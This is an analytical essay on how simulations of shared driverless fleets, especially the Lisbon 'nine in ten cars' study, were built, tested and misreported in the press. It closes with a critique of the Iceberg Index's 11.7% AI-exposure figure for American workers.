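By 2015 several teams had simulated shared fleets, and their results seemed to support one another. The International Transport Forum reviewed five earlier studies and called the findings "well-aligned", because all five suggested that shared fleets could remove many vehicles and parking spaces.

The five studies agreed mainly on the direction of the effect. Fagnant and Kockelman's shared cars each replaced nearly twelve private ones, while the Singapore team needed a fleet more than a third the size of the existing one. The New Jersey study, by Zachariah and colleagues, had passengers walk to a taxi station and share rides from there, and the Forum's summary gives no fleet size for it. But all five based their demand on surveys or taxi records of present-day travel, even where they placed the trips at random, as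 Burns and his colleagues did. As the Forum describes them, none of the models has travellers respond to the new service by travelling more or less.

### Twenty-six studies side by side

Pernestål and Kristoffersson made a much broader comparison in 2019. They found 21 studies by searching two research databases and five more by following citations, keeping only simulations of passenger transport with explicitly driverless vehicles. Their main table lists each study's set-up, such as the size of the area and the share of trips that switch, and four results. Ordinary type marks inputs and italics mark outputs, because a quantity such as waiting time is an input in some studies and an output in others.

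| Result | Typical value | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per km, riding alone | €0.50 | €0.25 to €0.53 in most studies, €0.87 in one |
| Cost per km, shared ride | €0.25 | €0.13 to €0.39 |
| Waiting time | 5 minutes | 0 to 10 minutes |
| Private cars replaced by one taxi | 12 riding alone, 16 with shared rides | 6 to 14 in most studies, 20 in one |
| Distance driven, riding alone | +10% to +15% | −34% to +195% |
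| Distance driven, shared rides | none given | −25% to +30% |

The researchers conclude that cost, waiting time and fleet size vary little between studies, but that distance driven varies a great deal. They attribute the variation in distance largely to assumptions about sharing and the value of time, which is how much a traveller would pay to save a minute.

The simulations agree on waiting time partly because most of the modellers set a maximum wait and adjusted the fleet until it met the limit. A typical wait of five minutes therefore largely reflects what they considered acceptable. Some also left passengers unserved if no car could reach them in time, which Pernestål and Kristoffersson call unrealistic for a service meant to replace private cars. Waits are much less stable when the fleet does not grow with demand. *The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (2026)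 simulated on-demand shuttles in two zones of Atlanta and found that tripling the number of riders pushed the longest 5% of waits above 53 minutes in one zone and 37 in the other.

The cost estimates share omissions that all make the service look cheaper. Pernestål and Kristoffersson note that the studies do not fully count the costs of fleet management, booking systems or cleaning, and ignore the extra energy that on-board computers use, which could raise a car's energy consumption by up to 35%.

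Both extremes for distance come from models in which people could change how they travel. The 34% fall is from the Seattle region, where the modellers set a fare close to Uber's and many people chose not to use the service. The 195% rise is the highest figure for any region of Switzerland, in a model where driverless taxis replaced public transport and attracted new trips.

Some of the spread in results comes from the studies' different baselines, not from the fleets. *Comparing Automated Shared Taxis and Conventional Bus Transit for a Small City* (Merlin, 2017) replaced only Ann Arbor's buses. Its single-passenger taxis drove twelve times as far as the buses had, but that ratio is little help in estimating the effect of replacing cars.

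The table's entry for Lisbon can mislead because its two figures come from runs that differ in three ways. The +91% for riding alone comes from the run with half adoption and no metro, while the +6% for shared rides comes from the run with full adoption and a metro. With full adoption and a metro in both runs, the figures are +44% for riding alone and +6% for shared rides.

### The same trips in Stockholm, with opposite results

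The two Stockholm fleets are easier to compare because both served the same 272,000 car trips. The distance driven rose by 24% with single riders and fell by 24% with shared rides. *Study of a Shared Autonomous Vehicles Based Mobility Solution in Stockholm* reports that the environmental benefit requires passengers to share rides, accept trips up to 30% longer (15% on average) and allow a ten-minute window for the start. If they accept no loss of service, traffic rises. The simulation does not show which kind of passenger Stockholm has, so even whether traffic rises or falls depends on an assumption about passengers.

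The number of cars replaced also depends on how much delay passengers accept. In *Shared, self-driving cars could free up traffic*, a news item from the researchers' university, Larsson and Callahan report that 9,700 shared cars could replace the 136,000 used for commuting, or 14 each, if passengers wait six minutes and travel 13% longer. The figure of 20 in the 2019 comparison goes with an average wait of 8.4 minutes.

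Two shared fleets can serve the same number of trips per vehicle and still have replacement ratios that differ by a factor of two. Each shared taxi replaced 20 cars in Stockholm, while each shared car in Lisbon replaced fewer than ten. Stockholm's 136,000 cars made 272,000 trips, or two each, so a taxi that replaced 20 of them made about 40 trips a day. Lisbon's shared cars also handled 40 requests a day, but the fleet had to serve about four requests for every car in its baseline, including those of former bus passengers.

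### When agreement adds little

Suppose three studies each have an 80% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and a reader initially thinks yes and no are equally likely. If the studies' errors are independent and all three agree, the chance that they are right is 0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 98%. If instead all three rest on the same assumption, which has an 80% chance of holding, and contain no other errors, they are either all right or all wrong. Their agreement then leaves the chance at 80%, and adding more studies with the same assumption would not raise it.

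Assumptions spread when one team builds on another's work. Ruter (2019), Oslo's public transport company, took inspiration from the Lisbon studies and, like them, used current travel demand in its calculations. The International Transport Forum reused its own model for Helsinki, Auckland and Dublin. By 2024 researchers had published about a hundred agent-based studies of shared driverless vehicles, but ten covered Singapore, eight Austin and six Sioux Falls. The Sioux Falls studies usually represented the city with a test network of only 24 junctions.

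Agreement does count against errors that differ between studies. If teams with different programs, street maps and dispatchers all find that one shared car can do the work of many, a programming mistake in the Lisbon study is unlikely to explain the result. Mori, Fakhrmoosavi and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of the map directly in *How Do Network Completeness & OD Address Details Impact Traffic*. They simulated 15,000 shared cars in the Austin region, first on a planning network with about 40% of the region's road capacity (measured in lane-miles) and then on the full street map. With the full map, traffic spent 16% less time on the roads that both maps contain. The fleet's service barely changed, with each car making about 28 trips a day and the median wait staying between five and six minutes in every run. But every run used the same trips and the same fleet size, and the researchers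 expect larger differences with a smaller fleet.

Many teams also simulate only a tenth of the population to save computing time, and this shortcut does affect results for shared rides. Mori and colleagues cite a study of a small Japanese city in which a 10% sample was enough for single-passenger cars, but rides shared between strangers needed a 60% sample. With fewer people in the model, the dispatcher finds fewer matches, which tends to make pooling look worse than it would be.

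Disagreement between methods can be more informative than agreement between studies that use the same method. *Are shared automated vehicles good for public- or private-transport-oriented cities (or neither)?* (2024) contrasts simulations, which suggest that pooling could reduce the distance driven, with studies of how people choose their transport, which suggest that the new services would mostly attract public transport users and increase that distance. The choice studies try to find out who would ride, which the simulations assume.

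### Varying one assumption, then all of them

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one assumption and keeps the rest. In the main run of the Lisbon simulation, the distance driven is 6% above today's. With each assumption changed separately, the increase is 44% if nobody shares rides, 22% without the metro and 30% with half adoption.

The weakness of this test is that its result depends on the starting point. Halving adoption adds 23 percentage points to the headline run, but less than two to the run without shared rides or a metro, which is already at +89%. Changing one thing at a time misses most of these interactions, where one effect depends on another.

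Variance-based analysis varies everything together and asks how much of the total variation each assumption explains. If Y is the result and Xᵢ is one assumption, the first-order index is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y)

To calculate it, the modeller fixes Xᵢ at one value, averages the result over all the other assumptions, repeats this for every value of Xᵢ, and compares the variance of these averages with the variance of all the results. The total index also includes every interaction that involves Xᵢ:

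Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all assumptions except Xᵢ)] ÷ Var(Y)

The eight Lisbon runs cover every combination of two adoption levels, metro or no metro, and shared or single rides, so they are enough for a small version of this analysis. Distance averages 130% of today's figure in the four runs with shared rides and 169% in the four without. The first-order index for sharing is the variance of these two averages divided by the variance of all eight results, which is 384 ÷ 804, or 48%. The table gives each run equal weight.

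| Assumption | Number of cars, first-order | Number of cars, total | Distance, first-order | Distance, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full or half adoption | 94% | 96% | 9% | 16% |
| Metro or none | 3% | 5% | 34% | 37% |
| Shared or single rides | 1% | 1% | 48% | 57% |

The number of cars, and therefore whether nine in ten could be removed, depends almost entirely on adoption. Sharing has the largest influence on traffic.

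These percentages depend on the values that the team tried. Had it compared full adoption with 90%, adoption's share would have been far smaller. An assumption that never varies gets no share. All eight runs contain the same 1.2 million trips, so the table cannot show how much new travel would matter. According to Pernestål and Kristoffersson, most of the 26 studies did not test how sensitive their results were to demand.

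Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring influential factors of fleet and parking management*, varied demand, waiting limits, booking times and the balance between where trips start and end. They used taxi records from Chengdu, Shanghai and Manhattan and fitted regressions to the simulated results. A 1% increase in demand required about 1% more cars, and better-balanced trips offset part of the increase in cars. This supports the calculation that new travel would barely change the nine-in-ten figure, since the fleet would grow only in proportion to demand.

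The main obstacle to a full analysis is computing time. The usual method takes N × (d + 2) runs, where d is the number of assumptions and N is a sample size. *Sensitivity-driven Adaptive Contention Window Optimization for IEEE 802.11 based V2I Networks* (2026), a study of wireless communication with vehicles, could use an N of 8,192 because its model is a set of formulas. The Paris taxi model takes five hours a run, so analyzing five assumptions with an N of only 500 would take two years.

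Modellers can shorten this by screening first. *A Simulation of Ageing and Care Accessibility in Italian Inner Areas* (2025), an agent-based study, used the Morris method, which changes each input once from each of several random starting points, and then ran a variance-based analysis with about 2,000 runs in total. With ten starting points and five assumptions, the Paris model would need 60 runs, which would take less than two weeks. Modellers can also use an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) demonstrates one that needed 1,000 runs of a material-strength model.

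The standard calculation also requires inputs that vary independently, as *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) points out. Transport assumptions often vary together. For example, a city where few people will share rides probably also has few people who will sell their cars.

### Changing the rules

Some assumptions are rules, so varying the model's numbers won't reveal their effect. The modeller has to replace the rule and run the simulation again. In the Ann Arbor simulation, letting commuters drive when no taxi was nearby lowered the increase in distance from 34% to about 22%. In one Singapore model in the 2019 comparison, moving idle cars to where the dispatcher expected demand reduced the number of cars needed by 23% to 28%.

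The operator's goal is also a rule in these models. Many fleet models minimise the number of cars or the time passengers lose, but a company may prefer to maximise profit. *Simulation-based assessment of operational ridesharing strategies for shared autonomous vehicles* reports that profit-oriented objectives produced significantly more empty driving. No model in the 2019 comparison had two operators competing to provide the same service, although rival companies would each need cars near every caller.

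### Checking against the past

A model can also be tested by running it on a period whose outcome is known. Most transport models get a limited version of this test, in which the simulated traffic has to match counts on real roads. This checks only whether the model reproduces present traffic, and a model can pass for the wrong reason. Austin's planning agency, for example, added lanes to the main roads in its model network to make up for missing side streets, so the network has more than twice the real lane-miles of main roads. Mori and colleagues therefore question whether matching traffic counts validates a model with missing links.

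A harder test would be to start a fleet model in San Francisco in 2010, add ride-hailing at the fares companies charged, and check whether the model produces the 62% rise in delays that had occurred by 2016. A model with a fixed list of trips would probably fail. Passing would show that the model's travellers respond to a new service roughly as real ones did, though it wouldn't prove that the model is right about driverless fleets.

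### Writing the assumptions down

Nobody can test a rule without knowing that it exists. In 2006 the ecologist Volker Grimm and a large group of colleagues proposed a standard format for describing agent-based models, because readers often could not rebuild a model from the published account. They called it ODD, for overview, design concepts and details. The current version has seven parts, which for the Lisbon model would contain roughly the following:

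| Part | Content for Lisbon |
|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | Exploring a scenario, and the real patterns the model should reproduce |
| Entities, state variables and scales | Travellers, cars and a dispatcher; squares of 200 metres; one weekday |
| Process overview and scheduling | Who acts when; the dispatcher handles each request as it arrives |
| Design concepts | Travellers do not adapt; cars do not slow one another; one run per scenario |
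| Initialisation | Number of cars, where they start, whether buses run |
| Input data | The travel survey; road speeds for each hour |
| Submodels | The rule that assigns transport; limits on waiting and detours |

The format includes design concepts such as adaptation even when a model has none, so the modeller has to write "travellers do not adapt" instead of leaving it out. In the half-adoption runs, the modellers would have recorded the absence of buses under initialisation instead of in a sentence about parking. But the format covers only the model, so it can miss a baseline that the team applies afterwards, such as the 203,000 cars.

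Many fleet studies did not use it. In the online catalogue of CoMSES, a network of researchers who build such models, the entry for Merlin lists only a narrative description, and the entry for Lu and colleagues lists a narrative, flow charts and equations. Both entries list the code as not found.

### From conditions to an expectation

Suppose a reader knows all the conditions and still wants to know how many cars Lisbon should expect to have. That requires a probability for each outcome. A simple version uses three of the report's outcomes: 10% of today's cars with full adoption, 78% with half adoption and a metro, and 100% if nothing changes. With probabilities f, h and n that add up to 1,

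expected cars = 10% × f + 78% × h + 100% × n

The weights below are only illustrations.

| Full adoption | Half adoption | No change | Expected cars, share of today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 39% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 63% |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 73% |
| 5% | 25% | 70% | 90% |

Moving ten points of probability from "no change" to full adoption lowers the result by nine percentage points, while moving them to half adoption lowers it by about two. Even if "no change" is impossible, the probability of full adoption must be at least 41% for the expected number of cars to fall by half.

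The outcomes are uncertain, like the weights. If bus passengers do not become drivers, half adoption leaves about 57% of the cars instead of 78%, and the average in the third row falls from 73% to 65%. An average can also mislead a planner, because none of the three futures has 73% of today's cars. A city that built parking for 73% would have far too much with full adoption and too little with no change.

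The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for reporting one exact figure where the evidence does not support it. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) he gives the example of the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of laws for the US Congress. In 2010 it predicted, without giving a range, that the health-care reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Manski argues that stronger assumptions always make conclusions more precise but less credible. An analyst should therefore start with assumptions that most people would accept, report the range they allow, and then show how each further assumption narrows it.

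For Lisbon, a reader might accept only that full adoption has a 5% to 20% probability and half adoption a 20% to 40% probability. The expected number of cars would then be between 73% and 91% of today's. A narrower estimate would require justifying a narrower set of probabilities.

Officials often dislike ranges. Manski repeats a story about President Lyndon Johnson, who supposedly told an economist that ranges are for cattle and asked for a number. The complaint is partly fair, since a council has to build a definite number of parking spaces. But a range of 73% to 91% might lead it to build a garage that it can later convert to flats, which would look like a waste of money to someone who believes in a single figure.

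A range is also only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. The published results for single-passenger fleets range from −34% to +195%, but that range depends on what 26 teams chose to simulate and isn't a measure of the uncertainty about traffic. If most of those teams held trips fixed, the true figure could easily lie in a part of the range that few of them explored, or outside it.

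## How "9 out of 10 cars" lost its conditions

The Lisbon researchers published eight scenarios, but most people know only one number from them. The nine-in-ten cut in cars depends on replacing all car and bus trips, sharing rides, having a metro and ending the simulation at the city limits, and it comes with 6% more driving. Writers who repeated the number in 2015 and 2016 each included only some of these details.

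### Inside the report

The International Transport Forum qualified the claim on the cover of its 2015 report. In the abstract, the Forum asks "What if all trips in a city were carried out" by shared driverless cars, and concludes that "up to" nine in ten cars could become redundant "under certain circumstances". It warns that total travel increases in most scenarios, and that the net benefit depends on the type of vehicle, the share of trips that move to the fleet and the public transport that remains.

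The heading in the executive summary is bolder: "Nearly the same mobility can be delivered with 10% of the cars". The sentence below it gives shared rides and high-capacity public transport as conditions, and the next heading states that car travel will probably increase. But in the abstract and executive summary, the researchers write of "a mid-sized European city" without naming Lisbon, although they caution in their Lisbon chapter that the local context limits how far the results transfer. The restriction to trips inside the city limits appears only in the body of the report, so journalists who read just the summary would not have seen it.

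The summary also overstates the result for parking. It claims that the fleets remove the need for on-street parking "in all cases examined", which is true only when the fleet replaces every car. In the best of the half-adoption runs, about 121,000 cars still need parking at once, and Lisbon has only 50,000 off-street spaces. The results chapter makes the same claim but qualifies it a few paragraphs later.

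### The first week of coverage

The Associated Press (2015) covered the study on 23 April, the day it came out, in *Study: Self-driving 'taxibots' could replace 9 in 10 cars*. It kept the condition about shared rides, reporting in the first sentence that traffic jams could end "provided people are prepared to ride-share with a robot driver". But it described complete replacement as "widespread use" and left out the extra driving. It also reported, correctly, that the number of cars would fall by 77% even if everyone rode alone and the city had no metro. In that scenario, traffic in the morning peak doubles, which the researchers called unmanageable. A reader of the story would have thought that this scenario would also cure congestion.

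The International Transport Forum issued its own media release a week later. The release names shared rides and a subway as the conditions for the largest reduction, and it states that total kilometres increase but gives no figure. It gives Lisbon as the source of the data but applies the result to "mid-sized cities" in general. It does not explain that the nine-in-ten result leaves no private cars in use, and it omits the half-adoption runs.

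The release also wrongly gives a 50% cut in the number of cars for the least effective scenario, single-passenger cars without a metro. The report's table has 46,249 cars remaining out of 203,000, a cut of 77%, as the Associated Press had already reported. No table in the report gives 50% for that scenario. That figure is halfway between 77% and 23%, the scenario's cut in cars on the road in the morning peak, but this may be a coincidence. The mistake made the Forum's case look weaker, so it was probably due to carelessness rather than promotion.

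Keeping the conditions took little effort. *How Self-Driving Shared Vehicles Could Take 90 Percent Of Cars Off City* (2015), published by The Auto Channel on the day of the release, had a headline as bold as any other, but its text was the report's abstract, including the phrase "certain circumstances" and the warning about extra travel.

### From "could" to "will"

Technology websites mostly kept the word "could" but mixed up the scenarios. Gizmodo's *Self-Driving “Taxibots” Could Eliminate 9 Out of Every 10 Cars*, which credits a post on Medium as its source, applies the nine-in-ten figure to cars "on the road", but the report gives a 65% cut for cars on the road at the peak. The article attaches the condition about public transport only to the 65% figure, and describes that transport as "buses and trains", although the simulation had removed buses. It also leaves out the extra driving.

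*How driverless cars will free cities from congestion*, on the Singapore-based site Eco-Business, opened by claiming that driverless cars could remove nine in ten cars and make expensive rail infrastructure unnecessary. Futurism's *Futuristic Simulation Finds Self-Driving “Taxibots” Will Eliminate 90% Of Cars* combined the same two claims, which come from different runs of the simulation. Without the metro, the best fleet removes 87% of cars, still close to nine in ten, but the distance driven rises by 22%, compared with 6% with the metro.

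A photo caption in Eco-Business also presents the scenario as a forecast, saying that the Forum "predicts" the nine-in-ten result, although the article itself places the study in a hypothetical city "at some unnamed time in the future".

Futurism's headline and CleanTechnica's 2016 headline both use "will". Both articles describe the taxis as "a marriage of mass carpooling and UPS delivery intelligence", a phrase that is not in the report, so at least one of the two writers was relying on somebody else's account. CleanTechnica's article is more cautious than its headline. Its writer quotes the report's sentence about shared rides and high-capacity public transport, and calls the scenario "utopian". But the writer also says that the study found a reduction in traffic, even though the distance driven rose in every run.

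The Forum itself dropped almost as many conditions. Its October 2015 release for a transport technology conference, *ITF promotes intelligent mobility at ITS World Congress in Bordeaux*, quotes José Viegas, the Forum's Secretary-General, as saying that cities can take nine in ten cars off their streets "if private cars are replaced by shared vehicles". This restored the condition that the April release had left out, but no longer mentioned Lisbon, the metro, shared rides or the extra kilometres. Viegas added that organising mobility more efficiently would "greatly reduce" emissions and congestion. The 2015 study did not support this, because it had not modelled emissions and its most favourable run had 9% more driving in the morning peak.

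| Text | Every car and bus trip replaced | Shared rides | Metro | More driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report, executive summary | yes | yes | yes | yes, +6% |
| Associated Press, April 2015 | "widespread use" | yes | implied | no |
| International Transport Forum release, April 2015 | no | yes | yes | yes, no figure |
| Gizmodo | no | yes | for the peak only | no |
| International Transport Forum release, October 2015 | private cars only | no | no | no, promises less congestion |
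| CleanTechnica, 2016 | no | yes | in a quotation | no, reports less traffic |

None of these texts mentions that the model left out every trip across the city limits.

### The 3% of 2016

The reported reduction grew in July 2016 with the follow-up study by Viegas and Martinez, in which Shared Taxis and minibuses replaced all trips by car, motorcycle, taxi and bus inside Lisbon, while the metro and trains kept running. According to the study's executive summary, the car fleet would be 3% of its current size. The International Transport Forum's media release, *Shared mobility solutions improve access to jobs, health services and education* (2016), said that the shared taxis and minibuses together could do the job with "only 3% of the current number of vehicles".

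Changing "cars" to "vehicles" makes the statement false, because the 3% excludes the minibuses, which bring the total to nearly 5%. The study's main table lists the minibuses separately, as 568% of today's number of buses. The difference matters little to a city that hopes to remove most of its cars, but anyone who compared the release with the table could have found the error.

The follow-up also assumed that nobody drives a private car in the urban core. The International Transport Forum researchers wrote that the public would not accept "such a radical and instant change". The July release mentions the replacement of private cars only in a separate point about congestion. The September release, *New Mobility Solutions for Liveable Cities* (2016), is clearer because it explains that the modellers "replaced all scheduled buses and private cars" before giving the 3%. It also quotes Viegas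 on the difficulty of the transition. He suggested letting owners drive into the centre two days a week, which he said would cut congestion and emissions by 15%. The study's own figures are 13% for peak driving and 14% for emissions.

Other claims in the July release are better supported, such as the claim that public transport fares could fall by half or more without subsidies. In the study, the break-even price of a minibus ride is 39% of today's price when no private cars remain, and 45% when owners still make 60% of their car trips. The fare claim therefore holds even when so many private cars remain that traffic hardly falls.

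According to the July release, the new results "confirm and augment" the nine-in-ten finding. The confirmation is weak because they come from the same team, the same travel survey and a similar dispatcher. The headlines also left out a new result from the second study, which set driverless technology aside. Scheduling human drivers in shifts of four and eight hours raised the number of Shared Taxis by only 8%, from 5,886 to 6,339. Driverless technology may make such a service cheaper, but the reduction in cars comes from sharing vehicles and removing private ones.

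The trade press was unlikely to notice any of this from the releases. ITS International's *ITF presents latest results on impacts of shared urban mobility* (2016) reproduced the September release almost word for word, including the figure of three per cent "of today's number of vehicles".

### Critics who read the report

Some readers found the missing conditions. *Driverless taxis, driverless buses, and the future urban mobility mix* (June 2015), a guest post on the public transport blog Human Transit, examined the scenario with single passengers and no metro, in which the distance driven doubled but travel times barely increased. It traced this result to the model's low figures for how full Lisbon's roads are today. If those figures are wrong, the travel times may be wrong too.

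The same year, Bern Grush and John Niles, who run a website about the end of driving, published *What Do Robo-Taxi Simulations Tell Us?* They objected that the Lisbon model ignored people's wish to keep their cars and left out the suburbs. They called such simulations exciting but dangerous because they "promise disappointment later".

Robert Poole, director of transportation policy at the Reason Foundation, an American think tank that favours free markets, quoted Grush and Niles in August 2016 in the newsletter *Surface Transportation Innovations*. Poole had read the July release, found its claims "pretty amazing" and downloaded the study. The resulting article, in the Reason Foundation's *Surface Transportation News #154* (2016), makes three main objections:

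- The model in effect bans private cars.
- It covers only 37 square miles of central Lisbon, so it would fit a typical American region, where most people commute from suburb to suburb, very poorly.
- It ignores trip-chaining, the habit of combining errands with the journey to work.

The objection about private cars is the strongest, and the Forum's later work does not answer it. The objection about the suburbs was fair in 2016, and the Forum's 2017 regional model only partly answered it. According to ITS International's *Transition to Shared Mobility*, the distance driven at peak hours fell by 55% in the region, compared with 44% in the city alone, but the Forum did not use that model to test the 2015 fleet.

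The trip-chaining objection is partly right. The study lists it as a limitation, because each simulated user makes one trip and has no memory of earlier ones. If the travel survey recorded a stop at the supermarket, the model can serve it as two separate rides, but it cannot account for having to wait twice, or for the shopping that somebody would have left in the boot of a private car.

Poole also made a mistake in asking how minibuses could preserve drivers' jobs when they "will be driverless". The 2016 study assumed human drivers, and Poole had evidently carried the driverless cars over from the earlier study.

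The same month, a think tank on the other side of American politics restated the result with its main condition first. *Understanding the Limitations of Autonomous Vehicles and the Need for Public Transportation* (2016), from the Center for American Progress, states that "if nearly everyone in Lisbon sold their cars", a smaller fleet of driverless ones could replace them. This one-sentence version is accurate, but it contains no percentage, which may be why it made no headlines.

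### What the Forum could answer

The Forum has a good defence of its reports. It asked a what-if question on the cover, printed the increase in driving next to the cut in cars, and included a separate warning about the transition in the executive summary. It also said it had not modelled costs or new travel. Its staff kept this framing in later years. In slides for a conference in Italy, Furtado, Martinez and colleagues (2017) put the question "what if?" before the results and described the inputs as a real city, real routes and "real* trips". The asterisk is presumably there because the trips are synthetic. An article in the trade magazine TrafficInfraTech also says that the Forum "has only looked at" what-if scenarios.

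This defence does not cover the media releases, which the Forum also wrote. A what-if study cannot show that reorganised transport "will greatly reduce" congestion, least of all one that found more driving. The Forum also cannot blame journalists for omitting the condition of complete replacement in April 2015, because its own release had omitted it. However, the Forum does not claim in any of its texts that nine in ten cars *will* disappear, and it was headline writers who added "will".

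### Where exaggeration enters

The best-known research on this question concerns health news. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Petroc Sumner and colleagues at Cardiff University compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories. A third of the releases made a stronger causal claim than the article did. When a release exaggerated the causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. The pattern was similar for advice to readers and for conclusions about humans drawn from animal experiments. They found little sign that exaggerated releases attracted more coverage.

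The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some journalists may have got it from an interview or from the article's own abstract. In the Lisbon case, the claim that street parking disappears in every scenario began in the executive summary, passed into the April release, and reappeared in Gizmodo as a flat statement. The release did mention the extra driving. The Associated Press story left it out, but that story ran a week before the release, so the release cannot have caused the omission.

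People can repeat transport figures without their sources even when no press office is involved. The Reason Foundation newsletter that criticised the Lisbon study also reports on the familiar claim that drivers looking for parking make up 30% of city traffic. The researcher Steven Polzin traced the claim to a single paper, which averaged observations from 16 cities going back to 1927. One observation, from Freiburg in Germany, accounted for 40% of the average.

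### From headline to plan

It is harder to show that anyone planned on the nine-in-ten figure. Most documented uses are arguments in public debate, though a city plan or company document could still have treated the figure as a forecast. A commentary in Smart Cities Dive cited the study in the dispute over Toronto's Gardiner Expressway, an elevated motorway. It used the study to argue for rethinking public transport, but did explain that the researchers had replaced all human-driven cars. Oslo's public transport company, inspired by the Lisbon work, made its own calculations. Viegas was due to present the Forum's urban mobility work to transport ministers at a Bordeaux roundtable whose conclusions would go to the United Nations climate conference in Paris.

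The closest a company came to a forecast was probably a July 2016 opinion article in the *Seattle Times*. According to the Reason Foundation newsletter, Bryan Mistele, chief executive of the traffic data firm INRIX, argued in it that shared driverless vehicles would probably make Seattle's planned $54 billion public transport expansion obsolete before it opened. INRIX had been a partner in the Forum's 2016 study, but the newsletter does not connect his argument to the Lisbon figures. Those figures would have given it little support, because both the nine-in-ten scenario and the 3% rely on a metro.

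## The Iceberg Index and the claim that AI can replace 11.7% of workers

In late November 2025, news outlets reported that AI could already replace nearly 12% of American workers. The number comes from *The Iceberg Index* (2025), by Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and several other bodies. The 11.7% measures exposure, meaning the share of work, weighted by wages, that the researchers judge AI technically able to do. It does not count people who could lose their jobs. The headlines left out these conditions, as they had with the nine-in-ten figure for cars. The 11.7% is also not the output of a simulation in the way the Lisbon figure is.

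### How the index works

The team represented 151 million American workers in about 3,000 counties as agents, each with an occupation, a location and a set of skills. The skills come from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes 923 occupations and rates how important 109 general activities, skills and fields of knowledge are to each one. The team counted more than 32,000 skills, so most of them presumably come from O\*NET's written descriptions of tasks. Chopra and colleagues do not explain how they rated the importance of these skills.

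They then catalogued over 13,000 AI tools from the office automation platform Zapier, a directory called OpenTools, and programs that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software. A language model read each tool's description and inferred which skills the tool could perform. The team gave the model 600 occupations as examples, kept 300 to check it against, and reviewed the results by hand. They do not report how often the model was right.

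The report gives the formula for the index only in words. Each skill counts according to its importance, its automatability and its prevalence, and the result for an occupation lies between 0 and 100%. One way to write this is

E = Σ (i × p × a) ÷ Σ (i × p)

where the sums run over the occupation's skills, i is importance, p is prevalence and a is automatability, from 0 to 1. The national index would then be the average of E over all occupations, weighted by W, the total wages in each:

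Index = Σ (E × W) ÷ Σ W

The report does not define prevalence, so this reconstruction uses it to mean the share of workers in the occupation who use the skill.

Suppose an economy has 1,000 insurance claims clerks, who each earn $50,000. The ratings below are invented.

| Skill | Importance (1–5) | Prevalence | Weight | Is there an AI tool for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering data from forms | 3 | 100% | 3 | Yes |
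| Checking claims against the policy | 5 | 60% | 3 | Only for contracts in law firms |
| Talking to customers by phone | 4 | 50% | 2 | No |
| Inspecting damage | 5 | 40% | 2 | No |

If only data entry counts as automatable, the clerks' exposure is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%. If the law firms' tool also counts, that rises to 60%, and $30 million of the clerks' $50 million in wages is exposed. The economy also has 4,000 warehouse workers, who earn $37,500 each and have no exposure. The index for the whole economy is then $30 million ÷ $200 million, or 15%.

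In this economy, 15% of wages are exposed, 20% of workers have some exposure, and nobody has a job that AI could do entirely. A headline saying AI can replace 15% of workers would imply 750 people, a number that appears nowhere in the calculation. Exposure alone doesn't determine how many clerks would lose their jobs. If the tools worked perfectly, the weights matched working hours and the number of claims stayed the same, 400 clerks could do the work of 1,000. If cheaper processing then led to two and a half times as many claims, the company would still need all 1,000.

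The weights may not match the time workers spend using each skill. A skill can be vital but rarely used, like a pilot's ability to land with a failed engine, and a high importance rating would assign it a large share of the pilot's pay. Employers do not pay for skills separately, so the "wage value" of a skill is an accounting device.

### What counts as automatable

Chopra and colleagues count a skill as automatable if tools exist that a language model can use for the relevant tasks. They did not test how well the tools do the work. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of such measures, contrasts ratings of this kind with the Remote Labor Index, which measures how well AI agents do real remote work.

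The team also assumes that if AI has shown a skill in one occupation, it can use that skill in others. In the example, this assumption alone doubles the clerks' exposure. The researchers acknowledge that it makes the index an "upper bound" and may overestimate exposure in the near term. They write that scenarios could vary the assumption, but they publish no results without it.

Other choices lower the figure:

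| Assumption | Effect on the 11.7% |
|---|---|
| A skill counts if a tool for it exists, however well the tool works | Raises it |
| A skill that AI shows in one occupation counts in others | Raises it |
| Only packaged tools count, not everything the best models can do | Lowers it |
| Physical robots do not count | Lowers it |
| A language model judges each tool by its description | Unknown, but probably raises it if sellers describe their tools generously |

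The researchers call their estimates "conservative" because of the third assumption, and a few lines later use the term "upper bound". Each term fits one assumption, but neither describes the total unless somebody measures the size of the opposing effects. The catalogue dates from 2025, and AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so a new one would probably give a higher figure.

The table omits cost and adoption because exposure does not depend on them, though they affect how much work AI will actually take over. The appendix confusingly lists the likelihood of adoption as one of the index's four components but gives data sources only for the other three. Elsewhere the researchers write that the index makes no assumptions about adoption. Project Iceberg's *The Iceberg Index: Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the index excludes employers' decisions, regulation and economic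 incentives. It also explains that a score of 12% for an occupation means 12% of its wage value, "not 12% of jobs".

### A simulation that has not yet run

The abstract describes a simulation in which 151 million workers act as autonomous agents and interact with thousands of AI tools. The team's software can run such a simulation on Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer, but the 11.7% figure does not depend on any interaction. Chopra and colleagues write that the paper establishes the baseline index, and that simulation results on adoption "will be presented in future work".

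In the toy village, the number of cars depended on what the travellers did, and nobody could have read it off the list of trips. The index needs only the total wages and the exposure of each occupation. Two clerks with the same job and the same pay add the same amount to it, so a spreadsheet with 923 rows, one for each occupation, would give the same national figure as 151 million agents. In Axtell and Farmer's notation for a run, S′ = B(S, N), the number of interactions N is zero for the index.

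The index contains no rules of behaviour that could be wrong, so it avoids some of the problems of the fleet models. But it also cannot show how employers and workers respond to one another, and that ability would be the main reason to trust a simulation on a question like this. The size of the model and the computer does not make the 11.7% figure more accurate.

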